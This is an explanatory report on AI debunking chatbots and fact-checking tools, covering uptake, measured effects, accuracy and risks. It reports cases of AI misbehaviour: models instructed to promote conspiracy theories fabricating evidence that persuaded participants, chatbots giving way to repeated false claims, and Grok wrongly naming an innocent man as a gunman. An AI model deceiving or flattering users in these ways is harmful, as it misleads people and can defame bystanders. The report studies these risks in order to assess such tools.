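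Such comparisons need care because testing many characteristics can produce differences by chance. In the same experiment, the researchers tested 12 characteristics. Even if none of them mattered, 12 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²). The dialogue lowered women's belief by 17.3 points and men's by only 8.9, and this was the only one of the 12 differences to survive a standard correction for multiple tests. Yet it did not appear in the first experiment or in either of the original 2024 experiments, so it was probably a fluke. The differences in the table had weaker statistical support.

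It is therefore safer to rely on patterns that recur across experiments. The best supported is that the dialogue works better for people who trust AI more. When the researchers combined the second experiment with the two from 2024 (2,594 people in total), the dialogue lowered belief by 10.8 points among people with fairly low trust and 17.5 among those with fairly high trust. There is also some support for the importance of the belief, which had a statistically significant influence on the dialogue's effect in one of the 2024 experiments but not in the second experiment. The questions about friends and earlier counterarguments have been tried only once.

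The conversations may also work better for open-minded thinkers, meaning people who are willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. In the first of the 2024 experiments, the effect was 12.3 points for people who scored fairly low on open-minded thinking and 19.8 for those who scored fairly high. But they answered the questions that measured it about 12 days after the conversation, so some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had recently changed their minds.

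There is also a preregistered experiment on trust. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a misconception about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing political party, and some of these also saw a picture of its maker's chief executive with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then argued for the view most economists hold. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who had read no warning about bias and by 0.86 among those who had seen the picture, which is 28% less.

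The loss was larger when measured by complete reversals. Among people who had agreed strongly with the misconception, 34% completely reversed their view without the warning and 22% with it. Those who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, instead of ignoring the chatbot. They were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. Politicians who call AI biased could thus make each conversation less persuasive and discourage people from having another. But most of the persuasive effect survived the warning, among both Democrats and Republicans.

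In *Just the Facts*, age, education, religious belief and party made no statistically significant difference to the dialogue's effect, but the effect may depend on the theory being discussed. Across both experiments, belief fell most among people who thought the moon landings were faked, by about 21 points. It rose by almost 6 points among the 14 people who believed that COVID vaccines cause widespread serious harm. That sample is far too small to show that debunking backfires on this subject, and in the much larger experiment by Ballot and colleagues, vaccine sceptics' belief in COVID conspiracy theories fell.

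## Would the people who most need these tools choose to use them?

Probably not many would if the tool's only purpose is to correct false beliefs. Most of the evidence is indirect, because researchers have usually paid people to take part. On X, where anyone can ask an AI to check a post, people do so at least thousands of times a day, but they seem to ask mainly about posts they already doubt or want to argue with.

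### Uptake multiplied by effect

The average benefit to a group equals uptake in that group multiplied by the effect on those who use the tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a debunking chatbot lowers belief in a false claim by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but only 4% of believers use it. Average belief among all believers then falls by 0.4 points (0.04 × 10). A warning that lowers belief by only 2 points but reaches every believer lowers the average by 2 points, which is five times as much. The chatbot would need 20% uptake to match it. (This leaves out any benefit to non-users, for example if writers become more careful.)

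Uptake and effect both have to be measured among the people who need help. If 4% of the public installs a tool, uptake among people with a firm false belief might be 1%. Those who do install it may also be unusually willing to change their minds. If so, we can't predict what an imposed tool would do by assuming it would affect everyone as much as it affects volunteers.

How the effect is spread across people matters as well as its average. If everyone's belief in a false claim about vaccines falls by 2 points, perhaps nobody makes a different decision, but if some people's belief falls by 10 points, a few of them might get vaccinated.

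### The NewsGuard experiment

In the summer of 2020, Kevin Aslett and four colleagues tested the browser extension NewsGuard on people's own computers, and reported the results in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*. NewsGuard's journalists, not an AI, score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false content. In search results and social media feeds, the extension puts a green shield beside sites that score 60 or more and a red one beside those that score lower.

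The researchers recruited American adults through the survey company YouGov and asked whether they were willing to install a browser extension. They then offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install NewsGuard. 3,337 people completed surveys before and after, and 968 participants also shared records of the websites they visited.

The article gives inconsistent figures for how many people in the incentive group installed the extension. In one passage, 95% had it running at the first check and 80% at both checks, while in another, 57% of those who finished the second survey had installed it. All of these figures are far above ordinary uptake, since only about 1% of the control group already had NewsGuard, although it was free at the time.

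After three to four weeks, the group offered the incentive had not measurably changed how much reliable or unreliable news it read. All the estimated effects on browsing were smaller than 0.08 standard deviations. The extension also made no detectable difference to trust in the media or to belief in six false statements about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. These averages include people who were offered the incentive but didn't install the extension, so they reflect both how many people installed it and how it affected them. Even if only 57% installed it, the effect on those people's browsing would be below about 0.14 standard deviations (0.08 ÷ 0.57), which is still small.

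One likely reason is that most participants had little to improve. The news they read had an average score of 87.6 before the experiment, and only 1.5% of participants had an average below 60.

The tenth of participants with the worst news diets did seem to improve. The average score of the news they read rose by 5.4% while the extension worked. In July, NewsGuard began charging $2.99 a month and the shields stopped showing ratings to people who didn't pay. In the first two weeks of that month, the improvement was 8.6%, perhaps because people had learned which sites to avoid. These results are promising but not established. The group contained only about 97 people, the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and they found no significant effects among older people, Republicans or people with weak digital skills, who are more likely to see unreliable news.

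If the effect is real, the labels helped the people with the most to gain. But in Popular Science's *The biggest consumers of fake news may benefit*, Aslett said that such people are "probably not downloading these web extensions or turning these web extensions on". That is plausible, but it is an informed guess that his experiment could not test. Among participants with browsing records, those who installed NewsGuard when offered the incentive had been reading slightly more unreliable news than those who didn't, which points slightly the other way. So at least some people with poor news diets will accept such a tool if someone asks them and offers an incentive.

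### What payment hides

Paying people to install a tool is a good way to measure its effect. If only 1% of people install it unprompted, a study of 3,000 people would include about 30 users, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Those 30 would also differ from everyone else before they started using it. Offering the payment to a randomly chosen group produces many users and a fair comparison group.

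But the payment also replaces people's ordinary reasons for installing the tool or not, so a study that pays participants can show whether the tool works but not whether they would choose to use it. To measure willingness, researchers would have to offer the tool without a reward to people who hold false beliefs, then count how many install it and still have it months later. Martel and Rand came closer to measuring willingness when they found that people who distrust fact-checkers tend to turn warnings down.

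The same limit applies to the debunking dialogues. Costello and colleagues recruited participants for *Just the Facts* from an online panel, advertising a 17.5-minute study. These people presumably came to earn money, not to have a belief challenged. David Rand, one of the researchers, raised this problem in an interview (Hendrix 2024, *Using AI to Engage People about Conspiracy Beliefs*). He said the dialogues had worked even on people who were certain of their theory, but "they're still people that got paid to come into a survey experiment". He thought the biggest open question was what would happen with really hardcore believers outside a survey.

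### Who leaves a debunking chat

People who quit a paid study give up something to get away from it, so drop-out is a clue to how willing people are to use these tools. The table shows how many people left each task after starting it. In the experiments about the attack on Trump and the killing of Kirk, Costello and colleagues assigned about twice as many people to the debunking dialogue as to each of the other tasks. In the reading task, people read a list of facts in those two experiments and a single message from the AI in *Just the Facts*.

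| Experiment | Debunking dialogue | Unrelated chat | Reading task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 32 | 3 | 0 |
| Kirk | 28 | 12 | 3 |
| *Just the Facts* | 18 (5.1%) | 5 (2.4%) | 3 (0.8%) |

In the Trump experiment, roughly 8% of the people in the debunking dialogue quit, about five times the rate for the unrelated chat. This suggests that some people dislike having an AI contradict them. But in the Kirk experiment the two rates were almost the same, and in *Just the Facts* the difference comes from very few people. Some people probably quit because typing replies to a chatbot takes effort, whatever the subject, since the fewest people quit the reading tasks in all three experiments.

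The people who left were not obviously the hardest to persuade. In the Trump experiment, they trusted AI slightly more than those who stayed. In both the Trump and Kirk experiments, the two groups' conspiracy beliefs did not differ detectably at the start. Telling people what the AI is trying to do may not drive them away either. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, one version told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Overall, 2.9% of people dropped out, and the rate did not differ significantly between versions.

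More than nine in ten people therefore finished even the least popular dialogue. But they had already agreed to take part and expected payment, whereas someone at home can close a chat window without losing any payment. Drop-out in a paid study is best treated as a minimum for how many people would leave such a chat at home, and it doesn't show how many would never open one.

### Who asks an AI to check posts

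The largest body of evidence on voluntary use comes from Grok, a chatbot made by xAI and built into X. Users can tag Grok in a reply to a post, ask whether the post is true and get a public answer, usually within minutes. They can tag Perplexity, a rival AI, in the same way.

Demand is large, but estimates vary. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied English-language fact-checking requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) gives that study's revised count as 1,555,275, or more than 6,000 a day. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) counted 7.1 million posts prompting Grok, in all languages, in the last week of August 2025. It classified 21.7% of a sample of interactions from late summer and autumn 2025 as fact-checking. If the same share applied to that August week, people made about 1.5 million fact-checking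 requests in seven days. The gap probably reflects different languages, dates and definitions of a request. Both estimates suggest that many people will use an AI fact-checker when it is free, already in front of them and easy to call with a few words.

Some voluntary tools reach groups that others have trouble reaching. About two-thirds of DebunkBot's visitors leaned towards the Democrats, but Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. The reverse was true for Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, so Republicans don't only question their opponents. This is encouraging because American conservatives visit untrustworthy sites more often. But party is a crude measure of need, and a Republican who asks Grok questions may be more careful than one who doesn't.

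Grok's users are also unusually active. Mei and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of them had posted at least 1,000 times on X. Someone who reads posts about the flu jab but never writes any would be unlikely to ask Grok about them, particularly since the request is public.

It is less clear whether people make a habit of asking. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 76.8% of the users in its data had prompted Grok only once. But the study used a random sample of Grok's replies, so someone who asked many times could easily appear only once. The data also come from Grok's first three months on X, when many people were probably just trying it out.

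The requests suggest that people use Grok more to settle doubts than to test their own convictions. Wack and Warren examined 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. An AI coder classified about 24% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question, for example because the user wanted to mock the person who had posted. Of the posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Grok makes mistakes, so the exact share is uncertain, but people evidently doubt a lot of accurate content. Likewise, in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, participants who could choose when to see ChatGPT's verdicts did not single out the false headlines to check. A tool that people use only when they feel doubt will therefore often confirm true posts, which has some value.

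Many fact-checking requests are about somebody else's beliefs. Mei and colleagues describe users who ask Grok to decide a dispute or to take their side in one, and they found that fact-checking was more common deep in a conversation than at its start. The person who holds the false belief may then receive a correction that an opponent asked for. Such corrections could reach people who would never ask for one themselves. But they also resemble the public corrections in the 2021 Twitter experiment, after which the people corrected shared more low-quality and toxic content.

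Few bystanders benefit from Grok's answers because few people see them. In Mei and colleagues' sample, half of the replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, and the median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views.

Grok may be taking effort away from Community Notes. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a working paper in which Zhou and Hou projected the programme's earlier trend forward and compared it with what happened after Grok arrived. The numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection within three months. If Grok caused the fall, a tool that mostly informs the person who asks has partly replaced one that informs every reader, and the total benefit could shrink even as the number of fact-checks grows. But a projected trend is weak evidence of cause, and most of the posts people ask about would have had no visible note anyway,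 since Wack and Warren found one on only 3.3% of them.

### Would believers accept an invitation to argue?

Evidence from Grok is of little use for predicting who would agree to a debunking dialogue, because asking whether a post is true takes a few seconds, while defending a cherished theory against a chatbot takes several minutes and some courage.

Some people have used the public DebunkBot site without being paid, though its visitors were not typical believers. The site's presentation may partly explain this. It invites people to test their beliefs against an AI and asks whether they will change their minds. Dollman found this slightly antagonistic, since visitors could feel that they win by not changing their minds, and the name implies that whatever they type is bunk. A site that offered to look into the evidence for a theory might attract more people who believe it.

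The researchers have also considered reaching believers where they already are. Rand told Hendrix that he wanted to post invitations in conspiracy forums on Reddit. Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind* mentions another proposal, to buy Google advertisements on search terms that conspiracy theorists often use. These could reach people while they are looking for information about a theory. But many people ignore advertisements, and those who click on one offering to challenge a theory may be the ones who already have doubts. Since an advertiser can often pay only for clicks, such a campaign could be worth running even if very few people responded, though it wouldn't change average belief much.

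Another approach is to contact believers first. In *Towards Designing Social Interventions for Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers used openly labelled bot accounts to reply to people in two Reddit communities. Neutral, evidence-based replies drew positive engagement from people who deny climate change, so at least some believers will knowingly talk to a machine that disagrees with them. However, a friendly reply doesn't show that someone has changed their mind, and people who write back are more willing to talk than those who scroll past. This method is also only partly voluntary, because people can choose whether to continue the conversation but not whether to receive the first message.

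### Ways to raise voluntary use

**Payment** has the clearest evidence of any method. It suits dialogues better than warning tools because a dialogue happens once, whereas someone paid to install a warning tool could still ignore it. In *Just the Facts*, the full dialogue moved an extra 21.6% of believers below the midpoint of the belief scale. At a hypothetical $5 in payments per conversation, the cost would be about $23 for each extra person who came to think the theory was probably false ($5 ÷ 0.216). That is cheap if the belief is dangerous. But some people would invent a belief to collect the money, and a health agency that paid vaccine sceptics to talk to its chatbot might look as if it were bribing them.

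Trusted messengers might persuade people who would refuse an official tool. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, but that people's politics affected how they responded to verdicts they knew came from Grok. Perplexity's verdicts did not divide people in this way. The messenger could also be a person. Rand suggested to Hendrix that an AI could propose things to say to volunteers who already argue with conspiracy theorists online. A trusted volunteer or friend would then present the AI's evidence, and only that person would have to choose the tool. The approach is limited by the number of people willing to have the argument.

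A relative can also bring in the tool itself. In Taiwan, one member of a family group on the messaging app LINE can cover the whole group by adding a chatbot called Meiyu, which replies when someone posts a message that matches a known rumour. Suppose 4% of people would add such a bot and everyone belongs to one family group of ten. If the willing people were scattered at random, about 34% of groups would include at least one of them (1 − 0.96¹⁰). The real figure would probably be lower, because families tend to share attitudes, and a relative who dislikes the bot may insist that it be removed. The bot is also imposed on the other members, who didn't choose it and whose messages it has to read, although they can object to the relative who added it.

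A more promising approach is to put fact-checking into something people already use for other reasons, as Grok does. In the sample from Bobek and colleagues, users asked Grok to verify something in 17.8% of prompts, but they asked for information in 36.6% and for an explanation, summary or translation of particular content in another 4.4%. Grok could correct false claims when answering these other requests too. If the man with the flu post asked only for an explanation of it, a good answer would still mention that most older people get vaccinated. He would get the correction without having doubted the post or installed anything. The assistant would have to mention such problems unprompted, though, and users might resent it if it did so too often.

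Letting people choose whose judgements they see removes one common reason for refusing a tool. *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which some users called platforms' labels judgmental and paternalistic, while others wanted stronger ones. The team tried an extreme form of choice, an AI that learned only from one user's own ratings of tweets and predicted how that user would rate others. This avoided imposing a platform's judgements, but the AI's predictions still swayed users' judgements, and more so over time. The effect disappeared when users had to give reasons for their ratings. Such a tool might stop someone from carelessly sharing a post they would doubt on reflection. But if they firmly believe a false claim, the tool would tend to predict that they will find it accurate,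 and so reinforce the mistake.

More choice can therefore raise uptake while reducing the effect on each user. If uptake rose from 4% to 40% but the effect fell from 10 points to half a point, the average benefit across everyone offered the tool would fall from 0.4 points to 0.2.

A compromise would be to offer several fact-checkers with different politics but the same standard of accuracy. The left- and right-leaning chatbots that He and colleagues built were both right about most headlines, so a conservative who chose the right-leaning one would still receive mostly correct verdicts. Existing AI systems disagree more. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same posts, Renault and colleagues found that they agreed 52.6% of the time, and that in 13.6% of cases one rated the post true and the other false. Users offered a choice of such systems could pick whichever gave the verdict they wanted,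 and those who wanted no verdict would still use none of them.

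## What harm could mistaken or misused AI warnings do?

The most common harm would probably be a warning on a true article, which would make a reader doubt something they should believe. Most of what most people read is true, so even a fairly accurate tool would often make this mistake if it ran for everyone. A rarer but worse harm would occur if the tool's owner used it to mislead people. In experiments, AI has been about as good at talking people into conspiracy theories as out of them.

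### How often would a warning be right?

Suppose a tool catches 90% of false articles and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. An ordinary reader and a heavy consumer of false news, who relies on dubious sites, each read 10,000 articles. False articles make up 2% of what the ordinary reader sees and 40% of what the heavy consumer sees.

| | Ordinary reader | Heavy consumer |
|---|---|---|
| False articles read | 200 | 4,000 |
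| Correct warnings | 180 | 3,600 |
| Wrong warnings | 490 | 300 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 27% | 92% |
| False articles without a warning | 20 | 400 |

The tool is identical in both columns. Most of its warnings to the ordinary reader are wrong because that person reads 9,800 true articles that it could wrongly flag and only 200 false ones. If *p* is the share of articles that are false, the share of warnings that are right is 0.9*p* ÷ (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). Most warnings are right only when *p* is above about 5%. On Facebook in 2020, untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw.

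Such a tool could easily do the ordinary reader more harm than good. This reader would get almost three wrong warnings for each correct one, and in the experiments by He and colleagues, a "false" verdict lowered trust in true headlines slightly more than in false ones. The reader might learn to ignore the warnings, but would then also ignore the 180 correct ones.

The heavy consumer can usually trust a warning but should be more careful about articles without one. About 7% of their unmarked articles are false (400 of 6,100), compared with 0.2% of the ordinary reader's.

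The example assumes that the tool is equally accurate for both people. In practice, true articles on dubious sites may be slanted and harder to judge. But even if the tool wrongly flagged 15% of the heavy consumer's true articles, 80% of that person's warnings would be right.

Suppose the tool runs for a group made up of ten heavy consumers of false news and 990 ordinary readers. Only about 30% of all the warnings would be right, and more than 99% of the wrong ones would go to ordinary readers. The tool is therefore far less reliable when a platform imposes it on everyone than when it is used only by those who need it.

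Making the tool opt-in would not solve this by itself, because the people who install it may be ordinary readers who already get mostly reliable news. Checking only the posts people ask about is more likely to help. Wack and Warren studied requests to Grok and found that, of the posts it judged either true or false, it judged about half false. If half of such posts really are false, about 95% of the example tool's "false" verdicts on them would be right.

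A tool for everyone would need a much lower false positive rate. For 90% of the ordinary reader's warnings to be right, a tool that catches 90% of false articles could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of true ones.

### How accurate are AI systems now?

Chatbots are now fairly good at rejecting false claims, but the tests provide much less evidence about how often they reject true ones. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots in July on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question, such as whether something had happened, and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

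On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Chatbots were also less likely than ordinary search results to leave a false story completely unchallenged.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. They usually debunked the stories, but left them unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. Google's summaries were usually right. Those from Microsoft's Bing usually failed, though Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. Some did, but readers may stop before they reach it. Meta's chatbot treated a fake report about Ukrainian soldiers as genuine and mentioned its doubts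 only in the sixth paragraph.

Every story in this test was false, so a chatbot that rejected every claim would have scored perfectly. The test therefore measures how many false stories a chatbot catches, the 90% in the example above. It does not measure how many true stories it wrongly flags, the 5%, which matters more for a tool that runs for everyone. The chatbots that He and colleagues built are a better guide because they had to judge true headlines too, and they judged 80% to 91% of headlines correctly. But those figures don't show how many of the errors were false positives, and the consequences for ordinary readers depend heavily on that.

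The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims online and recorded 39 major errors over five months. Chatbots gave some of these wrong answers even though Full Fact had already published fact-checks of the claims. One error was a false positive, in which Grok dismissed a genuine police video as old footage. The count doesn't give an error rate, but it shows that current systems still make serious mistakes.

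Full Fact has also begun testing chatbots regularly, as it describes in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. For ten weeks, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the most sensitive subjects. However, some answers presented outdated information as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A warning tool with the same weakness might flag an accurate article about a new policy because the article contradicts the old one.

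In 2025, public broadcasters in 18 countries found significant problems in 45% of more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 31% had problems with sourcing, 20% contained factual inaccuracies and 14% lacked context. The 20% figure is more relevant than the 45% to whether a warning's verdict is correct. But sourcing matters too, since a reader can check a warning only if its link supports it. NPR cites a more recent study in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries were not supported by the sources cited.

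### Do chatbots give way under pressure?

Unlike a label, a chatbot can change its answer when a reader objects. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona. The researchers wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation.

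The weakest model, ChatGPT 3.5, agreed with three of the statements the first time and with 18 by the fiftieth. Across all repetitions, it endorsed the falsehood in 12.3% of its replies, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and less than 1.5% for the other five models. Some models switched between accepting and rejecting the same statement. When the researchers showed the models their own mistaken replies in a new conversation, most corrected them, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four.

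All seven models are old, and few people would repeat a sentence 50 times. But someone who has defended a theory for years might argue with a chatbot at home for much longer than the three rounds in most debunking experiments. If it finally agreed, they would have a new reason to believe the theory.

A chatbot instructed never to back down would avoid this, but it would also hold its position when the person is right. A better instruction is to check the evidence again when someone objects. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look again at its evidence and sources usually produces a better answer.

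### Breaking news

AI fact-checkers are least reliable just after a major event, when people most want to know what is true. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* lists several errors from September 2025. A day after Charlie Kirk was killed, Perplexity's account on X posted that he was "still alive". Grok called a genuine video of the shooting a "meme edit" and said that Kirk was fine. It also named a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto as the gunman and attributed this to CNN and the *New York Times*. Thousands of posts were accusing the man of the killing.

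In the Kirk experiment by Costello and colleagues, Gemini denied the murder in 34 conversations, roughly 3% of the debunking dialogues. The mistake was uncommon but serious, because it was about whether the event had happened at all.

Chatbots have made similar errors in other crises. During the Israel-Iran war in June 2025, a false story spread that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran. In an audit by NewsGuard (2025), six of 11 chatbots repeated the story six days after it appeared, and the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X "fact-checked" it as true. Full Fact found in August 2026 that chatbots were still unreliable on breaking news such as the Iran war.

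Web search doesn't reliably prevent these errors, because in the first hours after news breaks there may be more rumours online than reliable reports. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion, told NPR that in his research AI tools were wrong more often when there were many dubious sources and few reliable ones.

A tool can reduce these errors by declining to answer, but chatbots now decline less often. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated falsehoods twice as often as a year earlier. Over that year, developers had given them web access and made them answer more questions, which made them more useful for some questions but also more likely to pass on rumours.

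Waiting too long to warn people can also do harm. Within a week of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged. A tool that waited a week to be sure would be too late for many of them. A reasonable compromise is for the tool to report what reliable sources have confirmed and leave the rest open. In the Kirk case, that would have meant confirming his death but not naming the gunman until the police did.

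### Theories that prove true

Some conspiracy theories turn out to be true, and a tool that warns against those could help the people responsible hide what they did, even if its average accuracy is high. In a set of experiments described below, an AI fact-checker rated 91% of participants' conspiracy theories false and 2% true. A tool that called every theory false would be right about the great majority, but wrong whenever powerful people really had done something in secret.

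Costello and colleagues write that they would expect and hope for debunking to fail when an unfolding conspiracy is real, at least if evidence of it is available. But in the first days, such evidence is often unavailable. In their Trump experiment, the dialogue lowered belief even though the AI had few facts and relied more on advice to be cautious. The same advice might work just as well against a true theory. Nobody has tested this properly, because researchers can't tell in the first week which theories will prove true.

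A warning tool that gives priority to official statements and established news outlets will be right most of the time. But when officials are hiding something, their denials will be among the first things it finds. In the Kirk experiment, the debunking dialogue increased trust in the official explanation by 5.1 points compared with an unrelated chat. That is an improvement if the explanation is correct, but such a dialogue could also increase trust in a false one.

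Careful wording would reduce the harm from mistaken warnings. The warning "no reliable source has confirmed this" can be accurate when it appears even if the theory later proves true, unlike the warning "false". The tool should also record who saw each warning so that it can tell them if the verdict changes, although storing what people read creates a privacy risk.

A mistaken warning could also make people less willing to accept later ones. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) cites the view that debunking can show a lack of empathy for a community's genuine concerns and alienate the people it is meant to reach. If the concern then proves justified, people would have good reason to distrust the tool, even when it is right about something else.

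### Deliberate misuse

The errors described so far are accidental, but a tool's owner could also use it to spread falsehoods deliberately. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues tested how well this works in conversation. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly instructed the AI to argue for or against the theory. They allowed it to invent evidence in all but the third experiment.

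In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. In the second they used the ordinary version, and in the third they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth they tested newer models with their usual safeguards. Another AI rated the AI's checkable claims in support of the theory, and the last column shows how many it rated false.

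| Model | Rise in belief when AI argued for the theory | Fall when AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

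In the first two experiments, which used GPT-4o, the AI was about equally persuasive in both directions, and the ordinary version's safeguards made no clear difference. One person in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government used chemtrails (supposed chemicals in aircraft trails) to control behaviour. After the AI supplied invented evidence, their confidence rose to 99%.

Debunking had one advantage in the first experiment, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for the misleading conversations. So the AI was better at getting people to abandon a theory than at turning uncertain people into firm believers.

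Participants didn't seem to notice that the AI was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the misleading AI as more informative than the debunking AI, with stronger arguments and no more bias. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, slightly more after the misleading ones (0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37). The misleading AI may have seemed friendlier because it supported a theory that people already found partly credible. The result on ratings is less secure than the result on belief, because the debunking AI received higher ratings in a pooled analysis of all four experiments in the paper.

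**Telling the AI to be accurate** cut the misleading effect by about two-thirds without clearly weakening debunking. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the AI didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to present facts. It still raised belief in the theories slightly on average, because accurate facts can mislead when they are chosen selectively or given without context, as in the flu post from the beginning. A safeguard that checks claims one at a time would miss this kind of deception.

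GPT-5.2, which is not in the table, tried to promote a theory in only 21.4% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused to take part in 15.6%, so belief fell by 14 points on average. A capable model can therefore resist this kind of instruction, but the other three newer models mostly complied.

The damage was also reversible. After the misleading conversations, participants learned that the AI might have lied to them, and another AI corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The person with the chemtrails theory ended at 10%. These results are encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favourable, because the correction came immediately and the second AI could read the whole earlier conversation and the first AI's instructions. Someone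 misled by a dishonest chatbot at home might never learn that they needed a correction.

People were also more cautious about what they would post. The share who would post in favour of their theory fell by about 24 percentage points after the debunking conversations in the fourth experiment, but rose by at most nine points after the misleading ones for any model, and none of these rises was statistically significant. Misleading conversations may therefore spread false beliefs to other people less than their effect on participants' own beliefs suggests, although the participants only wrote imaginary posts.

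These experiments tested conversations, not warnings. But a dishonest owner could easily misuse warnings by putting them on true reports, which would probably lower trust in those reports, as mistaken warnings do. The owner could also write only accurate notes, but put them under every report of a minister's misconduct and never under the minister's own false claims. Outsiders can check whether the notes they see are accurate, but a pattern in the missing notes is much harder to notice.

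Outsiders can also try to manipulate a tool whose operators are honest. Lawfare describes state-backed propaganda outlets that imitate legitimate news sites, often mainly so that AI models will pick up and repeat their claims. The same method might make a tool flag a true story, if enough sites appeared to debunk it. Search engines share this risk, since NPR found that AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search results did. But a two-line warning gives readers a single verdict, without the several sources they could compare in search results.

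### When readers rely on the tool too much

Any of these errors does more damage if readers stop checking for themselves. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when that information was blatantly wrong.

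Some participants also saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and others had a button that checked the answer. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Some of them could choose whether to click and may already have been suspicious, so the button may not have caused the whole drop. Still, the result suggests that a line saying "AI can make mistakes" under each warning would do little to protect readers.

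Many people may not notice AI's mistakes. In YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, about 11% of people who used AI every day to find facts said they had never known it to make something up. Of these daily users, 43% rated their trust in AI chatbots at six or more on the trust scale, compared with 14% of everyone who used AI. Trust was lower among people who often noticed invented answers. Noticing mistakes may reduce trust, or people who trust AI may not look for mistakes.

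The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories suggest that trust in AI is the more important risk. People who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction it argued, while frequent users shifted theirs less. Frequent users may have learned where AI goes wrong, or sceptical people may use it more. Either way, a campaign to make the public trust AI warnings would also make people easier to mislead with them.

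### A channel that nobody can switch off

A mandatory tool makes each of these failures more serious, even if it is no less accurate than an optional one, partly because everyone gets the same mistake at once. Suppose readers split equally among three tools, each of which wrongly flags 5% of true articles, and that the tools' mistakes are independent. All three would wrongly flag the same article only once in every 8,000 true articles (0.05³). If everyone had to use one of these tools, every reader would get a wrong warning on 1 in 20 true articles. The average reader would see as many wrong warnings either way, but with three tools, most mistakes would leave other readers who saw no warning and could point out the error. Real AI systems often learn from similar text and search the same web, so their mistakes aren't independent, and the advantage of having several tools would be smaller.

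The harm a mistake does also depends on how many people see it. Most of Grok's replies get few views, but if its claim about the innocent banker had appeared as an official warning under every post about Kirk, millions might have seen it.

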